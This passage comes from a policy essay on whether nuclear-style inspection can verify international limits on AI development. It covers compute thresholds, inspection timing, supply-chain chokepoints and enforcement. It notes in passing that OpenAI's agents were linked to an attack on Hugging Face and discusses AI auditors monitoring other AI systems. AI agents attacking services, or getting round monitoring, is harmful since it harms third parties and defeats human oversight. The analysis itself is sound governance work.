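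According to Libnanews' *AI*, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind the October letter, wants an international authority modelled on medicines regulation, with companies providing evidence of a model's benefits and harms before they release it. This model of regulation suits AI better than nuclear safeguards in one respect, because medicines regulators are used to judging evidence that they can't physically weigh. But Koonin objects that a drug has a fixed composition and a mechanism that scientists can test, whereas people can use the same AI model in a huge number of ways.

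An AI inspectorate is unlikely to have a threshold as simple as the 25 kg of U-235 used in nuclear safeguards. Without one, it is harder to justify certifying models as safe, but there is more reason to want independent evaluators, because a company can more easily be lenient with its own models when the result depends on judgement.

### Better algorithms shrink the significant quantity

Nuclear plants have also become easier to hide, since centrifuges need far less electricity than calutrons, but a bomb still needs roughly the same amount of HEU whichever machine enriched it. In AI, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls as the technology improves. Hidden sites can therefore be smaller, as the earlier examples showed, and limits on declared sites become less effective. Daley points out in War on the Rocks that a training run can stay within a limit and still produce a model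 that the limit was meant to prevent.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computation needed to train a particular dangerous model halves every year.

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed | Chips needed for a 180-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 3 × 10^24 | 500 |
| 10 | 10^23 | 16 |

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but by the last row of the table inspectors would be looking for hardware that fits in a cupboard. Wasil argues that an agreement only has to last long enough for a joint international laboratory to learn how to build advanced AI safely, which he imagines might take 10, 30 or 50 years. On the table's assumptions, a limit on computing power would be almost impossible to enforce after ten years. Progress may slow down, and governments could restrict chips as well, but 30 or 50 years looks very optimistic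 for an agreement that relies mainly on limiting computing power.

A fixed limit on operations is therefore a temporary tool. Inspectors who also saw a company's research could tell when the limit no longer matched the danger, which they couldn't learn from a power meter.

### Harm may come before the next visit

Nuclear negotiators think in terms of "breakout time", the time a state would need to get a bomb after deciding to build one. The 2015 agreement with Iran was designed to keep this at about a year to give governments time to respond. Brundage thinks some important changes to an AI system could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he says the most dangerous activities may take months.

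A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If inspectors come every *T* hours, and a violation at a random moment causes harm after *h* hours, the chance that they arrive in between is

h / T, as long as h is smaller than T.

If inspectors visit once a week and a violation that starts at a random time causes harm after six hours, the chance that they visit before the harm is 6/168, or less than 4%. A cheat who knew the schedule could reduce that chance to zero by waiting until the inspectors had left, as Iraq planned to do with its reactor fuel in November 1990.

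Nuclear safeguards were not always fast enough either. The IAEA aimed to detect diverted plutonium within a month, but it thought a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components sooner. Most states need years to complete a weapons project, though, so detection within a month could still be useful. By contrast, the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days, and OpenAI took another week to connect the attack to its own agents.

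Brundage hopes that trustworthy AI auditors will be able to watch other AI systems continuously, but admits that nobody knows how feasible this is. The AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack do not inspire much confidence. Until such auditors are reliable, inspectors could do more good by checking preventive controls in advance, such as whether a single engineer can switch off the monitoring.

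This is the most serious technical objection. Independent checking still has value, but an inspector who arrives after an irreversible harm can only explain what happened.

### How much regulation does Koonin rule out?

Koonin ranks technologies by how easy they are to detect. He puts nuclear weapons at the easy end and biological weapons in the middle, partly because companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. He puts AI at the hard end, saying there is nothing to detect and no facility to inspect. He concludes that governments cannot prevent capable AI from being developed around the world and that a comprehensive treaty would be futile.

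Brundage thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because "there is only one TSMC and one ASML", while nine states have nuclear weapons. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that are essential to chip factories. The largest data centres are also hard to overlook because they cost billions of dollars and use a great deal of electricity.

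Koonin and Brundage are each partly right, because they are talking about projects of different sizes. Koonin's claim that inspectors would have nothing to inspect is wrong for the largest training runs, but Brundage concedes that the top 100 data centres would be much harder to follow than the top 10, and the top 1,000 harder still. An agreement could work for as long as the most dangerous models needed the largest sites. The table above suggests that any given model may not need a huge site for very long, though the newest models may continue to need one.

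Koonin still supports some regulation. He would require American companies to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, tests and incidents, which a government body could read in confidence. He warns that a company could avoid supervision by moving abroad, but its data centres and their power supply would be much harder to move than its head office.

He prefers narrow international bans, such as on autonomous weapons without human control, AI that helps design biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on nuclear command systems. He says these would be easier to verify, but that seems doubtful, because somebody could use an existing model to design a pathogen on a few chips, leaving far less evidence than a large training run would. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could catch some of these attempts when the designer placed an order, but there is no obvious equivalent check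 for autonomous weapons. The better argument for narrow bans is political, since few governments would openly defend the things these bans prohibit.

### The strongest states would have to agree

Iraq accepted inspectors as a condition of a ceasefire, but nobody can impose such terms on the United States or China. At the Security Council in September, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulatory body, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). President Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may still support voluntary, nonbinding cooperation.

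Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official, replies that the IAEA looked just as impossible in 1953, when the United States and the Soviet Union held most of the world's nuclear capability, yet it was founded four years later. He proposes starting small, with a UN evaluation unit that AI companies would invite in on the same voluntary terms they already offer in Washington and London. This is sensible, but the nuclear precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the superpowers agreed to an agency that would mostly inspect other countries, and the NPT later exempted their weapons programmes.

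The START treaties are a better precedent. Wasil and colleagues describe how the two nuclear superpowers allowed each other routine inspections, short-notice visits to suspect sites and, under the first treaty, continuous monitoring of certain facilities. Neither had defeated the other, and each accepted inspection in order to learn what the other was doing.

Washington and Beijing may not want their AI development monitored. Daley points out that a country has no reason to share warnings of its progress if it expects a small lead to become permanent. Such a country also has little to gain from being watched. Trump told the General Assembly, "We're leading now over China by a lot", and said he meant to keep it that way.

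Koonin expects any agreement to fail for this reason. He argues that states keep promises when doing so requires little sacrifice, and cites decades of climate agreements that achieved far less than they promised. He also thinks democracies would obey limits on AI while authoritarian states cheated in secret. But this imbalance depends on his earlier claim that nobody could detect the cheating. If inspectors could detect it, even only at the largest sites, the imbalance would be smaller.

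His third argument is that voters will not give up better cancer diagnosis or faster drug development for long. This is a strong argument against banning AI progress, but a weak one against inspecting AI development. Under the NPT, states that accept inspectors still keep their nuclear power stations, and the IAEA helps them use nuclear energy peacefully.

For now, the strongest states will not accept an institution with real power over them, but each could still require independent checks at home.

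### What happens after inspectors find a violation?

The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish anyone. Wasil examines what happens after such a report in three cases, and also discusses the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, which has the same limitation.

In 2002 an opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran. Inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and negotiations eventually produced the 2015 agreement. The process was slow, but it worked for a time. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was still complying. Iran later began to break the agreement's limits.

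The OPCW suspended Syria's rights and privileges in 2021 over its use of chemical weapons, but Russia used its veto to protect Syria from stronger measures. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW never opened an official investigation, calling the evidence "insufficiently substantiated".

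Wasil concludes that international inspectors provide valuable information, that enforcement depends on what powerful governments want, and that compliance will rise and fall. His evidence best supports the point about enforcement. In Syria's case, uncertainty about the facts did not delay the response.

The earlier deterrence calculation can be adapted to show why this matters. It assumed that a cheat gains only if nobody finds out, but North Korea was caught and built its bomb anyway. If a cheat keeps the gain *G* even after exposure, and *q* is the chance that other governments agree on a punishment *S*, cheating pays whenever

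G > d × q × S.

Suppose the punishment for cheating would be five times as large as the gain, and inspectors detect 90% of violations. A state can then expect to gain by cheating if the chance that a detected violation is punished is below about 22%. Perfect detection would lower that threshold only to 20%, and inspection cannot deter anyone if violations are never punished. China and the United States can both veto Security Council action, so an AI inspectorate that depended on the Council could do little about a violation by either.

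Inspectors' findings can also have unintended effects. Before the June 2025 attacks on Iran, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said repeatedly that he could not be sure the country's enrichment programme was entirely peaceful. The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026) reports that Iran accused him of giving Israel an excuse to attack. Grossi was doing his job, and the IAEA would soon lose credibility if it hid its doubts. But a government deciding whether to admit AI inspectors might well remember what happened to Iran. Brundage takes the bombing as proof that a competent, neutral inspectorate cannot settle a conflict by itself, though he thinks the war might not have happened if the 2015 agreement had survived.

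Two rivals can enforce an agreement without the Security Council by making each side's restraint depend on the other's. When Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty in 2023, the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas, but both said they would still respect the limits on warheads. Each knew the other could build more. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would probably rest on a similar threat. If one side secretly trained a forbidden model, the other would start training too. The threat works only if inspectors discover the violation early enough for the other side to catch up.
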